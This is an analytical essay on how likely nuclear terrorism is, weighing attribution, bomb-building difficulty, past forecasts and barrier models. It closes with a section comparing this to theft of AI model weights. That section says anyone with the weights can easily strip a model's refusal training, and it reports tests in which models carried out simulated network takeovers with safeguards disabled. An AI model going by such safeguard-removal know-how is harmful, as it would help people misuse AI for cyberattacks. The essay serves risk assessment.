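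These percentages measure how often investigators identified the group, not how often they traced it to a government. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) argues that the government could be identified by elimination. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have more than one sponsor, and only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A government would also choose a group it had long trusted, which would make the connection easier to guess.

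That list is out of date, and Iran may now belong on it because it has a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors can no longer account for all of that stock, so Iran's leaders could claim that someone had stolen some of it. Lieber and Press thought using such an excuse would be nearly suicidal, because a country under suspicion would not get the benefit of the doubt. They expected other suspects to help the investigation in order to clear themselves, as Iran and Pakistan did after September 11.

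Investigators might not need to match the bomb's debris to a particular country's material. Press told a reader that matching requires a good library of samples from other countries, and that the American one has gaps. He puts more weight on intercepted communications, informants and diplomatic pressure, and notes that the United States had firmly attributed the September 11 attacks to al-Qaeda before the group claimed them.

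The evidence that attacks get attributed is strongest for those on the United States or its allies. Elsewhere, about a quarter of even the deadliest attacks went unattributed, so a government might hope to escape blame. That would be a poor gamble for a leader with a country to lose, but the chance of going unidentified is higher than the 97 percent figure suggests.

### North Korea as a seller

Allison worries that North Korea might supply a bomb out of greed rather than hatred. In his 2018 article, he notes that the country sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan, and that Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, described it as willing to "sell anything it has to anybody who has the cash to buy it". North Korea also supplied materials, designs and expertise for a plutonium-producing reactor in Syria, which Israel destroyed in 2007. Allison estimates that, had it survived, the reactor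 would have made enough plutonium for a dozen bombs by 2018.

North Korea faced few consequences for helping Syria build a reactor. In 2006 Bush had warned North Korea that he would hold it fully accountable for any transfer of nuclear weapons or material. When Israel told his administration about the reactor, the United States took no military action and urged Israel to go to the United Nations. Weeks after the Israeli strike, American negotiators returned to talks with North Korea, and within a year Bush had removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. Allison asks why its leaders would believe the next warning. He adds that sanctions give a government short of cash more reason to sell.

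But the Syrian deal was a sale to a state, which differs from supplying terrorists. Syria bought a reactor that would have needed years of work to yield a weapon. Its government had cities and an army to lose, so North Korea could expect it to keep the secret and think hard before using a bomb. A terrorist group with finished bomb material might use it within a year or two, and the seller would then be a suspect in the destruction of a city. American restraint over an unfinished reactor is weak evidence of how Washington would respond to such an attack. In Allison's own example of a future sale, the buyer is also a state, Iran.

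The distinction doesn't remove the danger. Lieber and Press consider a patron that wants the attack to happen, but a government selling for money may not care what the buyer does and may have no history with the group. Lieber and Press's short list of sponsors would then be less useful to investigators, though they would still have only a few nuclear-armed countries to consider, with North Korea among the first. A sale by North Korea to terrorists looks unlikely, but mainly because its leaders would fear the consequences, and Allison is right that unenforced warnings weaken that fear.

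### When a government loses control

The threat of retaliation deters leaders who control their weapons and expect to survive, so the strongest remaining route to a bomb is through state collapse or rogue officials. A regime about to fall has little to lose, and an officer who sells a weapon may expect his country to be punished rather than him. Leah points out that Lieber and Press's argument assumes the material comes from a state, not from an individual such as the renegade Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. Allison worries that a rogue commander could take a small battlefield weapon kept near a front line. Press accepts that a bomb might reach such a commander in the chaos after a regime fell, but says he and Lieber had not assessed that danger. A rogue official would still have to find a buyer he could trust, but he could offer far more than a few grams. Threats against his government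 would do little to stop him. Much would therefore depend on whether his fellow officers stayed loyal and how soon someone else could secure the site.

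## What stands between stolen material and a working bomb

A group that got enough bomb material from a dishonest employee, a smuggler or a rogue officer would still have to build a bomb with it. As far as anyone knows, no group has reached that stage. Experts therefore base their arguments about how hard this would be on official studies, a few exercises in bomb design, and what terrorists have managed with other difficult weapons.

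### The case that a capable group could do it

The 1977 congressional study, which drew on classified information, concluded that a small group of people who had never seen classified documents could "possibly" build a crude nuclear explosive. It judged that the group would need, at a minimum, someone able to follow the technical literature in several fields and an all-round technician. It estimated that the equipment would cost less than a million dollars.

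Almost thirty years later, Bunn and Wier (2006) reviewed that study and its successors in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* and came to a similar view. They call a nuclear attack one of the most difficult missions a terrorist group could attempt. But they see "few grounds for confidence" that a sophisticated group with enough material would fail.

Their main argument, based on the Manhattan Project's budget, is that someone who steals the material skips most of the work. They add that in 1998 the US Defense Department estimated that producing the material accounted for 90 percent of the overall difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. They reject the comparison with Iraq because Iraq spent its billions on producing the material.

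A budget is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though. Enrichment plants were expensive because they were enormous, while the design work cost far less but occupied some of the best physicists alive. But much of what those physicists had to discover is now in print, and parts of it were never very hard. Hans Bethe, one of the Manhattan Project's technical leaders, said that one scientist and two of his graduate students had worked out the principles of the simplest bomb in a summer.

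Bunn and Wier also think skeptics wrongly judge a terrorist bomb by military standards, which require weapons that are safe to store, work every time and fit on a missile. A terrorist group needs one device that works once, and may not care much about the safety of the people making it.

They cite three exercises as evidence. In the 1960s the US government asked young physicists with no weapons background to design a bomb from unclassified information. The physicists rejected the simplest type because they thought it would not impress future employers, and experts judged their harder design workable. In 1977 a Princeton undergraduate designed a bomb for a senior paper, which received an A and was then classified by the government. Later, Senator Joseph Biden asked the American weapons laboratories whether terrorists could make a crude bomb if they had the material. The laboratories said yes.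 According to Biden, they then legally built a device that lacked only the nuclear material and brought it to a secure Senate hearing room.

All three show that people outside secret weapons programs can get either the knowledge or the equipment, but none tested a clandestine group. The students and physicists worked openly on paper, and the people who built Biden's device worked at the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons.

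### The case that it could not

The physicists Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger worked on nuclear issues at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, which specializes in defense against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In *Use of nuclear and radiological weapons by terrorists?* (2005), they conclude that nuclear weapons are "most likely out of reach for terrorists". They doubt that even a stolen blueprint would help much, because a group would almost certainly have to adapt the design to whatever material it had, which would require understanding the design nearly as well as if it had started from nothing.

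Wirz and Egger also read the 1960s experiment differently. They point out that the young physicists had a weapons laboratory's library and could submit proposed experiments to experienced bomb designers, who calculated the results and reported back. Even with that help, the work took three person-years over two and a half years. Nobody built or tested their design, so it is unclear how powerful the bomb would have been.

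Wirz and Egger are firmest about the harder type of bomb, which they think no non-state group could make. They say the obstacles to making the simpler uranium type are clearly smaller but can't be ignored. Bunn and Wier see a very real possibility that a technically sophisticated group could make even the harder type. So the two pairs disagree more about stolen plutonium than about stolen uranium. Wirz and Egger's closing argument, that Iraq failed with $10 billion and 7,000 workers, is open to the objection that Bunn and Wier raise about Iraq.

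Mueller collects similar judgments from people who have worked on real weapons. Stephen Younger, a former head of weapons research at Los Alamos, calls it "far-fetched at best" to think that an isolated terrorist group with poor equipment could build a nuclear weapon. Richard Muller, a physicist who has seen bomb designs in detail, expects any team below the top level to produce a fizzle. Even Garwin, whose estimate of the overall risk is among the highest on record, wrote before September 11 that making the device "could be done, but not on a tight schedule and not with high confidence".

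A terrorist group also could not test its design first. Allison notes that the United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without a full test. Levi answers that the bomb's makers had spent years testing the separate parts of the problem, and that the work killed one of the project's physicists. A similar accident could end a small group's effort, since its few experts would be hard to replace. A mistake also has worse consequences for the builder than with other weapons. The Gilmore Commission, which advised the president and Congress on terrorism, warned that a group that missed any of the basic requirements would get a weapon with no significant nuclear yield, rather than a weaker nuclear weapon.

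Stealing a finished weapon would spare the group this work, but many weapons have electronic locks or will not arm outside their expected conditions of use. Younger says only a few people in the world know how to cause an unauthorized detonation. Bunn and Wier agree that it would be a considerable challenge, especially with modern weapons, but they add that terrorists could still make fearsome threats with a weapon they could not set off.

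### Secrecy against skill

Potter writes in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of Levi's book, that most specialists accept that a group could make a crude uranium bomb without a state's help. They agree much less on how skilled or how large the team would have to be. Team size matters because each recruit adds a skill but could also give the plot away.

Suppose, for illustration, that each specialist the group approaches has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. A group that needs three people would have about an 86 percent chance of staying hidden, and one that needs 20 would have about a 36 percent chance. If half the people it approached refused to join, the larger group would have to approach 40, and its chance of staying hidden would drop to about 13 percent. Bunn and Wier can be fairly pessimistic about stopping a plot at this stage because they think a group no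 larger than one al-Qaeda cell might be enough to build the bomb. Mueller can be confident that somebody will talk because he expects the work to need many scientists, machinists and managers.

In a widely publicized 2006 article, Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis described terrorists building a bomb on a remote "terror farm." Levi again takes a middle position. Potter reports that Levi finds the task much more demanding than they do and thinks experienced people to staff the farm would not be easy to find. Zimmerman and Lewis put the cost of the whole plot at $10 million, but Mueller thinks the bribes alone could come to ten times that, because anyone who learned the group's purpose could demand more money.

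A group can keep its secret by using only people it already trusts, but then it is limited to their skills. Al-Qaeda concluded that its attempt to make nerve gas with its own members had "resulted in a waste of effort and money". When its leaders went outside the group and consulted the two Pakistani nuclear scientists, Pakistani intelligence officers found out and the story reached the press.

The specialists would have reasons to refuse to take part. They would have to leave their jobs and families for months, and some of their absences would be noticed. Pakistan, for example, monitors many of its nuclear scientists even after they retire. If the bomb went off, or the police found it, investigators would start with the short list of people who could have made it.

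The September 11 attacks show that a terrorist group can keep a large secret for a long time, but they are poor evidence of technical ability. Mueller observes that the hijackers needed only simple weapons, some flight training and a small amount of money, and never had to rely on strangers or criminals. Bunn and Wier doubt that building a bomb requires a large fixed site, so they argue that losing its base in Afghanistan did not necessarily rule out a long project for al-Qaeda. They note that South Africa assembled its nuclear weapons in a building that looked like an ordinary warehouse, though its builders did not have to hide from their own police.

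### What Aum's laboratories achieved

Aum Shinrikyo never had bomb material, but its chemical and biological programs are the best-documented case of terrorists attempting a long technical project. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) is based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, led the study.

Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. In 1990 and again in 1993, members released what they hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, but nobody appears to have fallen ill. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* attributes the failure to crude production methods. Bleek thinks the sect most likely never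 had a harmful strain of either organism, and that several other weaknesses would have stopped it if it had.

Much of the trouble came from how the sect worked. Members feared that the police could trace an order from a legitimate supplier, so they turned to less reliable sources. The head of the program had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked practical experience with bacteria, which Danzig considers essential. When a batch had no effect on laboratory mice, the sect released it anyway.

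Asahara's decisions made things worse. Bleek attributes the revival of the biological program in 1992 to Asahara's whims rather than to any outside event. Meanwhile, some of his followers visited an archive in Serbia to read about machines for causing earthquakes. The scientists probably found it hard to tell a man they regarded as a prophet that his weapon did not work. After years of failure, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

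The sect also lost time to false alarms. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but its leaders thought the arrests meant a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities.

Aum's chemical program did better. Danzig argues in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that this was because people with the right training can follow a known recipe. Aum spent about $30 million on sarin and made enough to attack the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The attack was terrible, but it achieved little for the money and fell far short of the apocalypse the sect wanted.

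*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concludes that mass-casualty biological weapons may be far more difficult for terrorists than many people had claimed. Applying that lesson to a nuclear bomb takes more care, because the sarin attacks show that a religious sect can recruit scientists, build a factory and produce a working weapon. Mueller himself concedes that Aum's research facility counts against the idea that such a project is impossible. But Aum's record also shows that money and university degrees can't replace experience, and building a bomb takes experience with unusual materials that few people have ever handled.

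Aum could also fail, wait a year or two and try again. When neighbors complained about the smell from a release in 1993, the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. A group working with stolen uranium might have enough for only one device, and if the owners had noticed the theft, the world's intelligence agencies would be looking for it. Aum's record therefore supports the difficulty explanation more strongly than its final success with sarin suggests.

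### Why the experts still disagree

Bunn and Wier admit that only a terrorist nuclear catastrophe could prove their point beyond dispute. The other evidence covers the nuclear problem and the terrorist organization separately. Participants in the design exercises worked on the nuclear problem but didn't have to hide, pass loyalty tests or answer to an overbearing leader. Aum Shinrikyo's members worked under those conditions, but mainly on chemical and biological weapons.

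Much of the expert work is also secret. The CIA judged in November 2001 that there was a real possibility al-Qaeda could develop a crude device, but the assessment was classified, so outsiders could not check its reasoning. Wirz and Egger rely on an internal report their laboratory produced in 2000, and their published article is deliberately non-technical. The secrecy is reasonable, because terrorists could learn what to fix from a detailed account of why they would fail. But it means readers have to choose between experts whose arguments they can see only in outline.

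Weapons scientists may also have a reason to lean toward caution in public, since an expert who warns of a danger that never arrives risks much less than one who wrongly says there is no danger. Mueller quotes the journalist William Langewiesche's remark that "a declaration of safety can at any time be proved spectacularly wrong".

Both sides use the same 1987 paper by five Los Alamos scientists. Bunn and Wier, who cite it among the studies that found the task possible, consider it perhaps the most authoritative unclassified treatment, partly because the five had to agree on a text despite their different views. Mueller quotes its warnings that the work would take experts in several fields and many months of experiments, and that a failure to foresee the hazards "could bring the operation to a close". The five also thought a group could deal with the problems if it made adequate provision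 for them.

The wording of the official studies is consistent with this. "Possibly" and "might well be able to" could describe a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of success, so they don't give the numerical probability required for a chain model.

### How much rests on this step

In Bunn's scenarios for 2020, a group that already has the material has a 40% chance of making a working bomb in the pessimistic case and a 20% chance in the optimistic one. Even at 40%, the group is more likely to fail than succeed, so Bunn's model, the best-known alarmist one, already gives considerable weight to the difficulty of building a bomb.

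Bunn considers values from 0.2 to 0.4 plausible for this input. Lowering it alone from 0.4 to 0.2 in the pessimistic version cuts the ten-year risk of an attack from 27 percent to about 15 percent. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 in the optimistic version roughly doubles the risk, from 0.78 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The range of opinion is much wider than that. The pessimistic version would give a better than even chance of an attack over ten years if every group with material were certain to make a working bomb, but only about 0.3 percent if a group's chance of success were the 0.4 percent implied by Mueller's even odds at the workshop barriers. Someone who accepts everything Bunn assumes about the terrorists' motives and the guarding of material could still reach either result, depending on what he or she thinks a small group in hiding can build.

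## What decades without an attack show, and which barrier does most

No one can observe how often a hidden workshop would turn stolen uranium into a bomb, but no terrorist nuclear bomb has ever gone off. Critics can compare Allison's estimate with that record because he gave dates for it and offered to bet money on it.

### Allison's forecasts

In a chapter for the Cato Institute, Mueller quotes Allison writing in 1995 that, without a determined program of action, there was "every reason to anticipate acts of nuclear terrorism against American targets" by the end of the decade. No such attack occurred. In his 2004 book, Allison judged an attack within ten years more likely than not. Mueller quotes the book as predicting an attack on America, but in a 2018 article Allison described the forecast as covering a terrorist bomb anywhere in the world, which is easier to fulfil.

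Allison then bet skeptical colleagues $51 to their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would happen before December 31, 2014. He lost, and wrote that he was happy to have lost.

In the 2018 article he forecast again, putting the chance of an attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2024 at 51 percent or higher. He had reviewed what had raised and lowered the risk since 2004, but he said the number came from his gut and conceded that he might have slipped from analysis into advocacy. The new forecast implied a higher annual risk than the old one, because he made it at the end of 2017, when three years of the decade had already passed without an attack. A 51 percent chance spread evenly over ten years is about 6.9 percent a year, but over the remaining seven it is about 9.7 percent.

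That deadline also passed. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen reviewed the 25 years since September 11 in CTC Sentinel (2026) and found that terrorists had only experimented with crude unconventional weapons that killed few people.

Allison does not appear to have made a third forecast. His recent remarks have mostly been about states. In *Harvard's Graham Allison on the second Trump administration* (Mecklin, 2025), he calls eight decades without nuclear weapons used in war a remarkable achievement that nobody should take for granted. The Harvard Gazette's *Deterring the next nuclear arms race* (2026) covers a panel he joined that spring on China, Iran and nervous American allies.

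### Luck or prevention

Allison first answers his critics by comparing his estimate to a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time. An observer learns very little from one tails, which comes up 49 percent of the time, and even two in a row would come up about one time in four. He argues that only a lifetime of decades without an attack could show statistically that his estimate was wrong.

He also thinks governments made an attack less likely. By his account, the campaign against al-Qaeda left its surviving leaders spending most of their time trying to stay alive. American intelligence budgets doubled after September 11, and officials put 1,300 radiation detectors in the country's ports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School feature, one American-led program secured or removed more than four tons of bomb material, and President Obama said in 2016 that governments had "measurably reduced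 the risk". Stephen Flynn, a security scholar at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News in 2024 that years of investment were one reason no nuclear incident had happened, though he added "knock on wood". This makes it plausible that prevention helped, but governments measured only the material they removed, and nobody has a way to measure the risk itself.

The 2004 forecast was also conditional. In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison restated it as applying "if governments stay on autopilot". Governments didn't, so the decade without an attack can't refute it. He compares it with President Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, which he thinks failed to come true because it alarmed governments into creating the nonproliferation treaty. Mueller points out that Canada could easily have had nuclear weapons by the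 1960s but never made the effort, and that many other capable countries did not even consider it. Allison likewise credits prevention for the absence of nuclear terrorism, while Mueller thinks few terrorists wanted a bomb.

Prevention does not excuse the second forecast, however, because Allison's 51 percent estimate already took into account security improvements such as new guards and detectors. He concluded that other changes, such as North Korea's growing arsenal and the end of American cooperation with Russia, had canceled out those improvements. "We have also been falling further behind," he wrote. As he describes the bet he lost in 2014, it made no exception for better security either.

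### What a quiet decade is worth as evidence

The coin argument is correct but leaves out rival forecasts. A decade without an attack is evidence against a forecast to the extent that a rival forecast made such a decade more likely.

Suppose someone initially thinks the risk of an attack is equally likely to be 51 percent or 1 percent per decade. A decade without an attack has a 49 percent chance if the risk is 51 percent and a 99 percent chance if it is 1 percent. After one such decade, the probability that the risk is 51 percent is that estimate's share of the two chances combined, 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.99), or about 33 percent. After a second, it is about 20 percent. The table applies the same rule to other estimates, each compared with 1 percent and starting from even odds.

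| Estimated risk per decade | After one quiet decade | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% (Allison) | 33% | 20% | 3% |
| 29% (Bunn, 2006) | 42% | 34% | 16% |
| 10% | 48% | 45% | 38% |

Two decades without an attack have therefore weakened Allison's estimate by much more than "very little", though they are far from refuting it. Bunn's 29 percent estimate has held up better because it implied a 71 percent chance of a decade without an attack.

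The starting odds matter too. Someone who was 90 percent sure of Allison's figure in 2004, and gave the remaining 10 percent to the 1 percent estimate, would still be 69 percent sure of Allison's after two quiet decades. The result also depends on when the count starts. Mueller starts as early as 1946, when J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first bombs, said that three or four men could smuggle in the parts of a bomb and destroy New York. Counting from then would badly damage the alarmists' case, but unfairly, since their estimates assume groups like Aum and al-Qaeda. Counting three quiet decades from Aum's first efforts in 1993, and starting from even odds, would reduce confidence in Allison's figure to 11 percent and in Bunn's to 27.

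The highest estimate, Garwin's 20 percent a year, fits the absence of attacks worst. If it had been right in 2007 and stayed constant, the probability of no attack in the 19 years since would have been about 1.4 percent.

The same calculation is almost useless for choosing between low estimates. If one estimate puts the chance of an attack at 1 percent per decade and another puts it at 0.01 percent, the probability of a decade without an attack is 99 percent under the first and 99.99 percent under the second. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would, after two decades without an attack, give the lower one a probability of 50.5 percent. Two such decades reduced the probability of Allison's estimate to one in five, but it would take about 1,400 years without an attack to do the same to the 1 percent estimate.

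This difference affects how much is worth spending on prevention. Using Bunn's figure for the cost of an attack, a program that halved a 1 percent risk per decade would be worth $20 billion. At a hundredth of that risk, the same program would be worth $200 million. The United States spent as much as $500 million a year on securing and removing foreign bomb material, according to the Harvard Kennedy School feature, or up to $5 billion over a decade. That spending would be justified under the first risk estimate but not the second, and the absence of an attack doesn't show which estimate is right.

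### Looking for failures partway

A plot that gets partway leaves evidence even when no bomb goes off, so evidence of the earlier steps tests risk estimates better than the absence of explosions does. Bunn's pessimistic inputs from 2020 imply 12 attempts in 20 years, each with about a 19 percent chance of yielding a weapon or enough material for one. On those inputs, the chance that all 12 failed is only 8 percent. His optimistic inputs imply two attempts, each with about a 10 percent chance of success, and an 81 percent chance that both failed.

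No group is publicly known to have gotten that far. If outsiders would always find out, this favors the optimistic inputs by about ten to one, while the absence of an explosion favors them by less than two to one.

But some groups might have obtained material without the public finding out. Under the pessimistic inputs, 72 percent of the groups that obtained it would then fail to make a bomb or set it off, and some might have given up unnoticed. If the public learned of only half of such cases, the advantage of the optimistic inputs would shrink to about three to one. That is still stronger evidence than two decades without an attack, and it weighs against the higher estimates. It doesn't show whether groups failed to get material because they rarely tried or because somebody stopped them.

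### Taking away one barrier at a time

To see which barrier reduces the risk most, we can remove each in turn from Bunn's model and compare how far the risk rises. In the table, "certain" means that a step always succeeds, with all other inputs unchanged. The last column uses Bunn's pessimistic inputs but lowers the chance of making a working bomb from 40 percent to the 0.4 percent that Mueller's even odds imply.

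| Barrier removed | Optimistic inputs | Pessimistic inputs | Pessimistic, with 0.4% chance of a working bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78% | 27% | 0.3% |
| Getting a weapon or material is certain | 8.0% | 86% | 1.7% |
| Every group makes an attempt every year | 7.5% | 66% | 1.0% |
| Making a working bomb is certain | 3.9% | 57% | 57% |
| Delivering and detonating it is certain | 2.0% | 37% | 0.4% |

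Acquisition is the strongest barrier in both of Bunn's columns, followed by the rarity of attempts and then the difficulty of making the bomb. This ranking restates his assumptions, so it isn't independent evidence for denial. Removing a barrier divides the risk per attempt by the chance of success he gave that step, so the step with the lowest chance always appears to reduce risk the most. He gave acquisition about 10 percent and bomb-making 20 percent in the optimistic version, and he had no cases of bomb-making to base the 20 percent on.

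The last column shows how easily the ranking can change. With Mueller's odds for the workshop, bomb-making is by far the largest barrier. Someone who already thought the difficulty of building a bomb was the main barrier would get the result they expected, just as someone who favors denial of material does with Bunn's inputs.

The ranking also differs from the earlier comparison of Bunn's two columns, where intent accounted for most of the gap, because that comparison measured how unsure he was about each step. The ranking measures how much each step reduces the risk if his numbers are right.

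### Cases in which a barrier was missing

Some barriers to nuclear terrorism have been removed in the past, though seldom completely. Poorly guarded research reactors that nobody raided are the closest thing to a test of what happens without guards. Something else must have held terrorists back there, but without a theft, these cases can't show whether a thief could have built a bomb.

Aum Shinrikyo wanted a nuclear bomb and was rich. CTC Sentinel says it had access to hundreds of millions of dollars, and *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* puts its bank balance at $1 billion. Desire and money were not enough. But Aum faced both Russian refusals and difficult engineering, so its failure can't show which of them would have stopped it alone.

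In the smuggling cases, thieves had got past the guards but rarely had a buyer lined up. That supports the view that few groups are seeking a bomb, though the best-connected sellers may be the least likely to get caught. Mueller adds that the highly enriched uranium in known thefts totaled less than 16 pounds, while a crude bomb with a likely yield of one kiloton would need more than 100. This suggests that thieves could get samples but not enough for a weapon, which supports the view that denying access to material is a barrier.

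In reply on the amounts, Allison cites Bunn's testimony that nearly all of the seized material had gone unmissed until police found it. He also cites Porter Goss, then CIA director, who told senators in 2005 that enough Russian material was unaccounted for to make a weapon. Because accounts at bulk plants are imprecise, missing material has not necessarily been stolen, but known thefts still give only a minimum for the total stolen.

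A fourth case needs no nuclear material. Allison observes that in 2001 a person could have gotten odds of 1,000 to one by betting that no terrorist attack would kill more than 100 people in the United States over the next 16 years. Rifles, trucks and crowds were available throughout, and he thinks that American wars had given many more people a motive. He concludes that organizational capability "appears to have been terrorists' Achilles' heel". The planner of September 11 and one skilled al-Qaeda bomb-maker were rare exceptions. Nearly a decade after those 16 years ended, there has still been no attack that deadly. By Bergen's account, the deadliest in the country since September 11 was the shooting of 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

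This is a concession from Allison, the best-known alarmist. If most groups can't organize a large attack with weapons they can buy in a shop, the difficulty of getting uranium isn't the whole reason they haven't carried out a nuclear one. Allison doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks the threat could grow suddenly if a capable group appeared.

Chemical weapons are an intermediate case between rifles and nuclear bombs. According to CTC Sentinel, al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, using a chemical widely available in the Middle East for treating water. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, said that people were dying in the blasts but nobody was dying from the chlorine. The Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but it produced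 mustard gas only at low concentrations. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, even though the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a leading government researcher on biological weapons.

Guards had little to do with most of those disappointing results, so they are evidence that difficulty is the main barrier. But the comparison is limited, because a weak gas attack kills a few people, while even a crude nuclear device that worked poorly could kill thousands, so a group would not need to build one well.

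In each of these cases, one barrier was low but another held. No known group has had the desire, enough material and a safe place to work all at once.

### Why the barriers can't share out the credit

The model treats the number of attempts and the chance of success as separate inputs, but poor odds also discourage attempts. Mueller suggests that terrorist groups may have looked briefly at the possible routes to a bomb and found that the enormous effort required would probably fail.

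Removing one barrier would then lower others. In Bunn's optimistic column, the ten-year risk rises to 8 percent if the group is certain to acquire material but still makes only one attempt a decade. If easy access to material led it to make three attempts, the risk would be 22 percent. The table's figures are therefore probably too low for any barrier that terrorists know about.

The difficulty of an attack also helps the police detect it. *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse*, published by The Cipher Brief (2026), argues that a chemical or biological attack is so complex that security services should become aware of the planning. This applies even more to a nuclear plot, which would need rarer materials and skills. Some plots that end in arrest may therefore have been exposed because the work was difficult, which makes it unclear whether to credit the police or the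 difficulty for stopping them.

Even without such links, there is no single correct way to divide the credit, because the factors multiply. In the optimistic column, making acquisition certain raises the risk from 0.78 to 8 percent, or about 7 points. If the group also makes an attempt every year, the risk rises to 57 percent, another 49 points. In the opposite order, yearly attempts add about 7 points and certain acquisition adds 49. The barrier removed last appears to have prevented most of the risk, so an analyst can give either one most of the credit by choosing the order.

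When the risk is small, halving the chance of success at any step roughly halves the whole risk, however much that step explains the past absence of attacks. Additional money therefore does the most good at the step where halving that chance costs least. Governments can close a reactor or post more guards, but they have little control over the difficulty of building a bomb, and Allison lists the spread of nuclear know-how among the trends that are raising the risk. Guarding nuclear material could therefore be the best use of additional money even if the difficulty of building a bomb explains more of the absence of attacks.

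## What a thief of model weights still has to do

A group that steals uranium still has to make a bomb from it, whereas someone who steals model weights gets a model that the developer has already trained. The thief then has to get the model running, remove any safeguards that came with it, and use its output to cause harm. Depending on the harm, that last step can take almost no effort or months of laboratory work.

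### Getting the model to run

A large model won't run on an ordinary laptop. Suppose a stolen model has a trillion weights of one byte each, which makes a one-terabyte file. If specialized chips had 200 gigabytes of memory each, the thief would need at least five to hold the file and more to run the model. Leading developers seldom publish the size of models whose weights they don't release, so a real case could require more or fewer chips. Such hardware is expensive, but companies sell and rent it openly, unlike uranium enrichment plants.

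Companies charge for AI models by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Among open-weight models, it estimates the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices, and a thief would probably pay more, since a company can spread the cost of its machines over many customers. Even several times as much would be a tiny fraction of the $10 million that Zimmerman and Lewis estimated for a nuclear plot.

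The amount of hardware also affects how well the model performs. AISI compared seven models in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* and found that each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same further progress, with no sign of leveling off. A thief with a handful of chips would get less out of the same model than its developer does.

To act on its own, a model also needs software that passes its commands to a computer and shows it the results, but this is a smaller obstacle. AISI used only a simple program of this kind for the timed tests in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, still succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least eight hours.

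### Removing the safeguards

The provider's monitoring, filters and account bans run on its own computers, so a thief escapes them by taking the file. The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains in the weights, but AISI says that anyone with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. Refusals hardly hindered AISI's own tests of open-weight models.

A stolen model has no protection comparable to the electronic locks on many nuclear weapons, so removing its safeguards is probably the thief's easiest task.

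Tests with the safeguards switched off are better evidence of what a thief could get from a model than tests of a public chatbot, which show what an ordinary customer can get.

### Attacks on computer networks

The claim that stolen weights need no weaponization is strongest for hacking, because the target is another computer and the model can carry out the steps itself. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

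A 30 percent chance of finishing 32 steps means an average success rate of about 96 percent per step. At the even odds that Mueller gives terrorists at each barrier, the chance of finishing all 32 would be one in 4.3 billion. A long chain of steps therefore protects a target only if the attacker finds the individual steps hard. A hacker can also usually retry a failed step, which a group with stolen uranium may be unable to do.

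The attacker can also start over. If each attempt independently had a 30 percent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. On a real network the attempts wouldn't be independent, because the first failure might alert the company. In AISI's simulation, no one defended the network and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

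By May, AISI had tested a newer, more capable version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10, which the earlier version had never completed. Unlike stolen uranium, a stolen copy of the earlier version would have fallen behind, because the thief would not have received the improvement. It would still have been as dangerous as on the day of the theft.

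AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models did on it with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. A thief running one attack at a time at that speed could make about 11 attempts a week.

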